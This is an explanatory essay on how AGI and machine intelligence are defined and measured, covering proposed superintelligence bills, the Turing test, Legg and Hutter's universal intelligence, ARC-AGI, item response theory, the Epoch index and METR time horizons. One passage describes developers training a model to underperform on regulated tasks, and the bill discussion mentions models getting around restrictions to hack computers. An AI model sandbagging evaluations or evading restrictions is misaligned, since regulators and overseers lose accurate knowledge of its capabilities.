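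The companies have not explained these changes, so we can't conclude that they found AGI impossible to define, but fixed dates are easier to apply. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel under the October 2025 terms, but under the April terms it would not change how long the payments last.

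### Definitions in proposed laws

Lawmakers can't simply specify a date instead of a dangerous capability. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States and pause advanced AI development until new federal rules are in place. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

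*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. It also counts any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is very close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI, so it could include a system no more intelligent than an educated adult. Cappelletti's report says the bill covers systems that exceed human ability, which would exclude those that only match it. According to a BillTrack50 summary, an earlier Senate bill, from July 2025, defines AGI as systems with the "potential" to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. None of these descriptions includes a test.

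The ban would also cover any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, explains that the bill lists six such traits and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said current models can already automate research. They also said these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list.

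To obey this law, a laboratory would need to know what "greatly" means. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. Two people could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether doubling the rate is "greatly" accelerating it. Because some violations carry up to 20 years in prison, this ambiguity is a strong argument for writing a procedure and a number into the law.

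But developers could evade a precise number. If the law banned models that more than double the pace of research on a particular set of tasks, a developer could train a model to do badly on those tasks, or use three models that each fall just short. A vague definition can cover such tricks. Aguilera Briones notes that a rule meant to trigger protection early may sensibly accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in a rule for settling disputes. The sponsors may therefore have wanted a broad definition, though that would not help a researcher decide whether her work is a crime.

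### Passing the test and withholding the word

Supporters of a fixed test often accuse their opponents of moving the goalposts, by seeming to accept the test until a machine passes it and then deciding that intelligence is something else. Sometimes the opponents are evading the result, but a system can also pass in a way that shows the test was a bad one.

In 1979 the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Hofstadter's prediction was a guess about what winning at chess would require, not a definition of intelligence, and Deep Blue proved it wrong. People who refused to call Deep Blue intelligent were not changing what they meant by the word, since they had always expected an intelligent being to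 be able to do more than one thing.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about Turing's game by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type in the time allowed. The machine would pass by looking up its answers, and most people who knew this would deny that it was intelligent. The best objection is that nobody could build it. Even if each letter of a 1,000-letter conversation had only two sensible options, there would be about 10³⁰¹ conversations to store, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So Block's example shows that "intelligent" doesn't mean "able to pass", but it gives little reason to suspect that a real machine that passes is looking up its answers.

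GPT-4.5's success is a harder case, because GPT-4.5 can do many things besides chat. But it won partly by following instructions to give short answers and show little knowledge, and its interrogators mostly made small talk. Someone who accepted Turing's test because she expected searching questions about many subjects now knows that interrogators rarely ask them. She needn't call GPT-4.5 intelligent on the basis of this result alone, but she can't fairly treat the result as evidence that it lacks intelligence, since the game hardly tested for it.

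One way to detect evasion is to ask what the critic predicts the machine will fail to do. If a critic says that GPT-5 is not an AGI because it can't store new long-term memories, we can tell the model something today and see whether it remembers next week. The objection would also count against a person with the same problem, and the critic would have to drop it if a later model remembered. A critic who says only that a machine doesn't "really" understand, and who can't describe anything it will fail to do as a result, has given us nothing to check. She may still be right, perhaps because she is talking about consciousness, but she should then say that no test of performance would change her mind. If she instead keeps proposing tests and drops each one as soon as a machine passes, without finding any fault in the test, it is fair to accuse her of moving the goalposts.

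Defenders of a fixed test can also give up the ordinary meaning of "AGI" and use it as a technical term for a score of 100%, much as Boring wanted a technical term for what intelligence tests measure. A system with that score would then be an AGI by definition. But people care about AGI because they expect it to replace workers or threaten humanity, and these consequences don't follow from the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score is not a direct predictor of automation.

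The alcohol limit works because lawmakers had a purpose apart from the test. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 milligrams to 50 to reduce deaths and injuries on the road, not because the old blood tests were inaccurate. If "unfit to drive" had meant only "over 80 milligrams", a driver at 70 would have been fit by definition, and there would have been no safety reason to change the limit.

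## Defining machine intelligence by a theory, then testing it

Some researchers define intelligence before they build any test of it, so that they have grounds for calling a test bad. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defended this order by comparing intelligence with randomness. They preferred to define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern, and accepted that every set of tests will miss some patterns. If we instead defined it as one that passes a certain set of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all, and we would have to call it random. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that likewise didn't depend on a particular set of tests.

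### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter distilled definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. In each round it receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. Rewards take the place of instructions because a rat can't follow instructions but will learn to press a lever for food.

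In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show, and wins a dollar if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change her guess.

Legg and Hutter measure the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) measures the complexity of μ as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

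The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next number is 58. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that favors simple rules will do well in simple environments, which have most of the weight.

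Suppose there are only two environments, the coin game and a maze. The shortest program for the coin game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the maze is 5 (real programs would be much longer), so the coin game has a weight of 1/8 and the maze 1/32. An agent that is good at guessing earns 0.9 in the coin game but only 0.2 in the maze. Another that is good at planning earns 0.5 in the coin game and 1 in the maze.

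- Guesser: 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119
- Planner: 0.5/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.094

The guesser is more intelligent by this measure, because it does better in the simpler environment.

Deep Blue scores lower on this measure than a very basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. An agent's internal workings don't affect its score, so Block's imaginary machine, which looks up stored replies, would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

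### Choosing a language

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. We could add instructions to search through all environments for one with a K of more than a million, and then simulate it. The resulting program, perhaps 11,000 bits long, would simulate an environment whose shortest program has more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so no such program can exist.

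A tester can still estimate Υ by generating random programs and putting the agent in the environments they simulate. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) also suggests replacing K with a computable measure that accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. Another researcher had already used that measure to create sequence puzzles and tried them on people. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness scored several learning agents on random environments, but they had to choose a programming language and cut off environment programs that ran too long.

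The choice of language affects how long the shortest program is. Suppose we switch to a language that has a built-in command for mazes but no easy way to toss a coin. The shortest program for the maze is now 3 bits long, and the one for the coin game is 5.

- Guesser: 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 ≈ 0.053
- Planner: 0.5/32 + 1/8 ≈ 0.141

The planner is now well ahead, although neither agent has changed.

Switching to a new language can increase K by at most the length of a translator, because we can always run the old program with one. But even a translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of language can change how agents rank, though they expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that we can bring the score of any agent a computer can run as close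 as we like to the maximum by choosing a suitable language.

So the definition needs a convention before anyone can use it, much as Reichenbach thought length needed a coordinative definition. This convention is more troubling than the choice of a unit because it can change which of two systems counts as more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two rods is longer.

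Legg and Hutter also tried to avoid choosing how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds as it explores, and then 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are 900 and 936. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in each environment at 1, so that each environment determines how much early success counts. The choice is built into the environments and their weights, so it also depends partly on the language.

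### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet thought that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. If one person learns a card game in 20 rounds and another needs 200 to play equally well, the first seems to have learned more intelligently, unless she already knew a similar game. In 2019 Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. Leaving out many details, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

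difficulty of the new situations mastered / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose the game's difficulty is 12 and both players start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. If the quick learner has 2 units of experience and the slow learner has 22, they score 12/(2 + 2) = 3 and 12/(2 + 22) = 0.5. Chollet's full formula defines these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

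Legg and Hutter's measure also favours agents that learn quickly, but they denied that using less computing power makes an agent more intelligent. They argued that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. ARC Prize, Chollet's foundation, takes the opposite view on its leaderboard, where it plots scores against cost and describes true intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources.

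The rat example is persuasive, and cost is also hard to compare fairly. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, but the energy their brains used would have cost about 0.067 cents as electricity, roughly 19,000 times less. Rewarding cheapness can also give odd results. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without neural networks that scores 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each. Ranking by points per dollar would almost certainly put it ahead of models that solve over 90%.

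### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed his grid puzzles to keep prior knowledge and experience roughly equal. They contain no language and require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, and each puzzle has its own rule. Familiar games lack this control. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, pointed out that when a model plays Pokémon, its training data already includes the game, so its success may be partly recall.

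The first version of ARC-AGI came out in 2019 and remained unbeaten for five years. Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in late 2024, though it needed a great deal of computing power. ARC Prize (2025) interpreted the results from that period as showing that AI had moved beyond pure memorisation. In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has more complex puzzles meant to challenge a model's reasoning during the test.

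*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and that the best score was 24%. By March 2026 The Decoder considered both sets of puzzles effectively saturated, meaning that top systems scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Contest entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, took longer to reach high scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that the winner reached 91.25%.

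ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. At its release, humans scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with the same type of harness. The winning contest entry scored 72.56%.

### A better instrument or a different concept?

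Some of ARC Prize's changes clearly corrected flaws in the test. ARC Prize first compared AI systems with the second-best human on each level of a game. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match that standard. The baseline is now the median number of moves among people who finished the level. Chollet's definition does not include luck, which gave ARC Prize a reason to make this change.

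The move from puzzles to games also brought the test closer to the definition in one respect, because the games show how many moves a system needs to learn what to do. ARC Prize calls this the series' first formal measure of learning efficiency, although efficiency had been the core of Chollet's definition since 2019.

But the games also require a system to explore and work out its own goals, which the puzzles did not. ARC Prize changed the test after AI systems had done well on the old one, and the change is not evidence that the old scores were wrong. ARC Prize says it wants to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so it looks for tasks that people can do and current AI can't. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it also means that a score of 0.26% at launch partly reflects how ARC Prize chose the tasks and doesn't measure how far AI was from AGI.

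ARC Prize could have kept the first puzzles and restricted the prior knowledge and training data that systems could use. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. He argues that the original test is still unsaturated if we exclude large language models and systems that rely on a lot of synthetic data or human hints. A score under these restrictions is closer to Chollet's definition than an unrestricted score, because it limits both prior knowledge and experience.

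The offline contest limits computing power but not prior knowledge. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The system doesn't train on the test games, and it keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. But it uses a language model with 176 billion parameters that had learned a great deal before the contest. Frieder credits the result to many separate design and training choices. By Chollet's definition, we would have to account for the model's prior knowledge before we could say how intelligent the system is.

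The same problem affects the most impressive result so far. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI systems, but Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. So it learned these games from less experience of them than most people needed. Its moves don't show how much relevant knowledge it started with, and nobody has measured that for Astra or the human players.

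ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which may stretch the concept further. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire skills as people do, and most people can learn to drive a car but could not invent one. If the next test requires inventions that ordinary people could not produce, it will lack the human baseline that made the earlier versions easy to interpret.

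### Explication

Changing a concept is not always a mistake. In a later book on probability, Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that is useful in science. For example, people once counted whales as fish, and zoologists replaced that concept of fish with a narrower one that excludes whales. Carnap thought we can ask only whether such a replacement is satisfactory and whether another would be more so, and that it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong.

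Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, sets out Carnap's four criteria for replacing an old concept with a new one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, though considerable differences are allowed. It should have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant helping us state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. Exactness alone is not enough, since Carnap observed that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by a precise test, then given it up after finding no laws that connected it with anything else.

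On this view, we could accept a shift in the concept of intelligence with ARC-AGI-3 if its scores help us predict and explain more than scores on the earlier versions did. But we should then stop treating scores on the three versions as measurements on one scale.

Chen uses the criteria to compare six definitions of intelligence. The table gives his main reasons for and against each.

| Intelligence is … | For | Against |
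|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Easy to test and useful for studying people | Developers can build AI for the test alone |
| Solving complex problems | Useful in education and AI | "Complex" is not exact |
| Maximising reward | Very simple | People and machines value different rewards |
| Adapting to environments | Has wide support among experts | Would include bacteria |
| Learning efficiently | Draws attention to how systems learn | Would rank children above adults |
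| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to test | Would include weather forecasting systems |

Some of these objections are weak. Chen places Legg and Hutter's definition in the fourth group, but they measure intelligence on a scale, and a bacterium would presumably score very low. Chen also says that Chollet's definition assumes unlimited data, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that counts how much experience a system needs. Chen's point about learning curves is better. If one student learns faster up to 90% and another learns faster after that, we can't say which learns more efficiently until we choose a target.

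Chen proposes that an intelligent system forecasts well and benefits from its forecasts. If two people predict rain but only one takes an umbrella, the second condition explains why we think she is more intelligent. It also explains why a system that only forecasts is not intelligent at all. To test a laundry robot, Chen would ask it when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in, then check how wet they are at the end.

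This definition fits everyday uses of "intelligent" quite well, but it is less exact than Chen suggests. He gives no rule for deciding whether a robot that predicts the weather better is more intelligent than one that ends up with drier clothes. He defends the definition's exactness by arguing that it closely matches human prediction, which is a point about similarity. Chen criticises the reward definition because a person may play a puzzle game for fun while a machine plays for points, but his own definition has the same problem because "benefit" depends on what someone wants.

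Chen's assessment of AI is also out of date. In January 2026 he described AI systems as good at quick reactions but unable to simulate the results of their actions and update their predictions. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write its own tools for a maze game, it built a model of the moving guards and a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

### From definition to test

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce new ones. A system has this ability for a given concept if a chosen group of judges can't distinguish its examples from the originals by more than a set tolerance. If the concept is human conversation and the judges are people, the test is Turing's imitation game. Anyone who applies the definition has to choose the concept, the judges and the tolerance. Ng adds that the judges'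 margin of error has to be smaller than the tolerance, so they can't verify a performance finer than their own judgement.

Researchers must choose a programming language and a sample of environments to measure universal intelligence, and a range of tasks and a way to count prior knowledge to apply Chollet's definition. Two researchers who accept the same definition can make these choices differently and disagree about which system is more intelligent. A theory therefore doesn't remove the need for conventions, but it can give researchers reasons to criticise a test, as when ARC Prize removed the effect of luck. They would not have those reasons if the test defined intelligence.

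Laboratories can realise the kilogram with either a Kibble balance or a silicon sphere and get very nearly the same mass. The closest equivalent for Chollet's definition of intelligence is the pair of tests ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but their results disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and lower on ARC-AGI-3. If both tests are meant to measure everything Chollet defined, at least one of them does it badly. If each measures a part, someone has to decide how much each part counts.

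## Whether different AI benchmarks measure the same capability

Researchers can't easily tell from two tests alone whether they are poor measures of the same ability or good measures of different ones. They now have results from thousands of AI models on dozens of benchmarks, so they can look for patterns in the scores. A strict operationalist expects each test to measure a separate capability. A realist expects a few traits to produce most of the scores, so a model's results on some benchmarks should help predict its results on others.

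Successfully predicting one benchmark's scores from another's can't refute the operationalist, who can treat the correlation as a discovered regularity, like the agreement between distances measured by tape and by triangulation. The two sides disagree about why the scores are correlated. The scores might share a cause inside the models, or they might rise together only because newer models are bigger and have trained on more data of every kind.

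### Ability and difficulty

A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. To compare them, psychologists use item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. (Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.)

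Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and a = 1. On a question with difficulty 0, its chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. On a question with difficulty 2, it is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27. If a were 2, the chances would be about 0.88 and 0.12.

The discussion under *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a question measures some levels of ability more precisely than others. If a model's ability rises from 1 to 2, its chance of answering the easier question correctly rises from 73% to 88%. If its ability rises from 5 to 6, the chance rises from 99.3% to 99.8%, a change we could hardly detect. A benchmark that has become too easy therefore no longer separates the best models.

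The formula assumes that each model has a single ability, which could prove false. As long as a is positive, the model with more ability has a better chance on every question, so two models can swap order between benchmarks only through chance or differences in setup. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 swapped order between the ARC puzzles and the ARC games, but Sol's small lead on the puzzles may be noise, so a single ability could still explain both results. A large reversal that persisted on new questions would be much harder to explain with a single ability.

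### Linking two benchmarks

The formula depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention.

This causes no trouble within one benchmark, but it matters when we compare two. Suppose model P gets 73% on benchmark A and model Q gets 73% on benchmark B. For simplicity, suppose also that each benchmark's questions are equally difficult and that a is always 1. Each model's ability is then one unit above its benchmark's difficulty. If we set A's difficulty at 0, P's ability is 1. But B's difficulty could be −5 or 5, which would put Q's ability at −4 or 6, and the scores give us no reason to prefer either value.

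Suppose P also takes B and gets 27%. P's ability must be one unit below B's difficulty, so B is at 2 and Q is at 3. We could get the same information by putting some of A's questions into B. If we don't know B's discrimination either, we need at least two shared models of different ability.

Shared models connect two benchmarks the way a shared temperature range connects two thermometers. They let us put results from both benchmarks on one scale, but they don't guarantee that the benchmarks measure the same thing. If A tested algebra and B tested eyesight, we would still place Q at 3. With many shared models, we can check the assumption that one scale fits both benchmarks. If P's results imply that B is two units harder than A, and another model's results imply that B is three units easier, a single scale doesn't fit.

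According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic calculates its own version of a public capability index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### One large factor

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to find the abilities behind benchmark scores and adds a much larger study. These studies used the same kind of latent-variable model that psychologists apply to intelligence tests, or a closely related one.

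In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 34 tasks. They found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but the three-factor model fitted poorly, perhaps because the sample was small. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and cut them to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. They tried to sort the tasks into the categories of human ability that Hendrycks and colleagues later used to define AGI, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Ruan and colleagues found that one dimension captured about 80% of the variation among 77 models on seven benchmarks.

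Kearns took 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and compared their scores on 19 groups of multiple-choice problems, such as spotting sarcasm, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions. The average correlation between two groups was 0.64. It reached 0.93 for two groups that involve looking things up in a list, and fell to 0.11 between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the groups shared.

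These results are evidence against the idea that every benchmark measures something unrelated to the rest. They don't show that the large factor is a single ability, just as the correlations between human tests didn't settle the dispute between g and mutualism.

### Ability, size or shared training

Kearns suspects that the large factor mostly reflects model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network). Size accounted for about 47% of the variation in the factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

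That drop is smaller than one would expect if size were the whole explanation. Size was most closely tied to performance on a task about humorous misspellings of names, where it accounted for 52% of the variation. If tasks had only size in common, two tasks tied to it that closely would correlate at about 0.52, and most pairs would correlate less. The actual average correlation was above 0.52. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much training they received.

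Kearns proposes a better model, which adds size as an influence on the abilities and replaces the standard model's straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. The single large factor then breaks up into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that including size reveals the general factor to be "illusory". However, a version with the curve but without size gave nearly the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the large factor, with little contribution from size. The number of abilities we find in these models depends on the shape we assume for the relationship between ability and score.

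The three factors may be levels of difficulty rather than separate abilities. The first involves simple listing and parsing, the second reasoning and common sense, and the third keeping track of many steps, and each appears at a larger model size than the one before. If a task is so hard that small models can only guess, the real differences in its scores will be among large models, so those scores will tend to correlate best with scores on other hard tasks.

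Kearns also tested whether the new abilities predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the improvement came from a single task.

The factor could be real even if it were very closely linked to model size. Children's reading ability improves with age, and it is still a real ability. Size may make models more able in general, in which case controlling for size also removes real differences in ability. One test is whether size improves performance on each task in proportion to how strongly that task depends on the factor. If size helps much more on some tasks than the factor can explain, it must also affect performance in other ways.

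Kearns's analysis doesn't include release date or training data, either of which could make scores rise together. Models trained on the same websites tend to know the same facts and may have seen the same test questions. Many models on the leaderboard are also modified copies of one another, and the full set uses only 64 architectures, so the 4,395 models in the sample are not independent in the way that 4,395 unrelated people would be. The evidence for some common influence is good, but it doesn't yet show how much of that influence is an ability.

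### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts models on a single scale by combining results from 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method treats each benchmark much as item response theory treats a question, giving it a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to the discrimination parameter *a*.

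In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an index of 150 should score about 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply near its own difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

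Epoch sets the scale of its index by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius assigned numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water. These two scores have no margin of error because they are fixed by definition. A model with an index of 150 isn't 15% more capable than one with 130, because Epoch could equally have chosen 30 and 50.

The spacing between models on Epoch's index depends on a further assumption, that benchmark scores follow a particular S-shaped curve. This matters for claims about pace. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR drew on the index to estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. Suppose a company's models had scored 130, 140, 150 and then 170 on the index at equal time intervals. Its pace would have doubled in the last interval.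 If we squeezed the top of the scale so that 170 became 160, the models would keep their order but the pace would be constant. Epoch's assumption rules out this squeezing. The assumption is reasonable, but claims about pace depend on it, so they are less secure than claims about which model is ahead. Thomson's two temperature scales likewise put temperatures in the same order but spaced them differently.

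The index assumes one dimension, so a model's index can't be used to test whether one dimension is enough. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a reason to doubt that it is, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. If a visual puzzle is easier than a physics exam for people but harder for models, no single order of difficulty is right for both. The paper proposes measuring four abilities for each test-taker instead. Even among AI models, Epoch has found a second pattern in the scores, which it named "Claudiness" because it sets Anthropic's Claude models apart from the others. Opus 5's large lead over Sol on the ARC games is at least consistent with that pattern.

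### Task length as a scale

METR's time horizon has a unit that is easier to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it using 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which doesn't mean that it can work alone for that long. When GPT-5 completes such tasks, it is usually much faster than a person.

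To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates from the results. Suppose α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and we measure t in minutes. At 128 minutes, log₂ t is 7 and the right side is zero, so p is 50% and the horizon is 128 minutes. At 256 minutes, p is about 35%. For p to be at least 80%, the task can take a human at most about 26 minutes.

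*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR's time-horizon method is item response theory with an outside scale. METR calculates each task's difficulty from how long the task takes humans, instead of estimating it from the models' results. The Epoch index has no such scale, which makes it harder to interpret but lets it include almost any benchmark.

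The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's 228 current tasks were for 26 AI models and compared this with human time. Difficulty rose steadily with time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately when they allowed for this uneven relationship.

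### When tasks outrun human timings

The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do. If a model solves nearly everything, the results don't show where its success rate would start to fall, and a horizon of 20 hours may fit about as well as one of 50. Understanding AI reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

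Choices in the analysis also matter more as models reach the top of the range. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied mainly on estimates for the others. For timed tasks, it averages only the successful attempts. If three engineers finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, the task counts as two hours long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So the trend is more trustworthy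 than any single horizon, unless METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

Timing people on longer tasks is slow and expensive. Even the existing, incomplete timings took several researcher-years, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, which suggests training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Other analysts convert scores on the Epoch index into time horizons.

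All these methods extend a scale beyond the range in which anyone has checked it, as Wedgwood did with his clay. An AI judge that is accurate for four-hour tasks may be badly wrong about four-week ones, and the only way to find out is to have people do some four-week tasks. Until then, "a task that takes a person 200 hours" means a task that a person or model has estimated would take that long.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons converted from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion could be wrong, but METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Some of its new tasks depend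 on judgement. When models designed new evaluations, for example, METR's staff considered none of them useful. One horizon can't describe both kinds of work if models can write software that would take a person days but can't design a useful evaluation.

### What it is to have a capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without saying so. Using an average score means assuming that every question counts equally and that mistakes cancel out. Item response theory gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones, so two models with the same average can receive different ability estimates.

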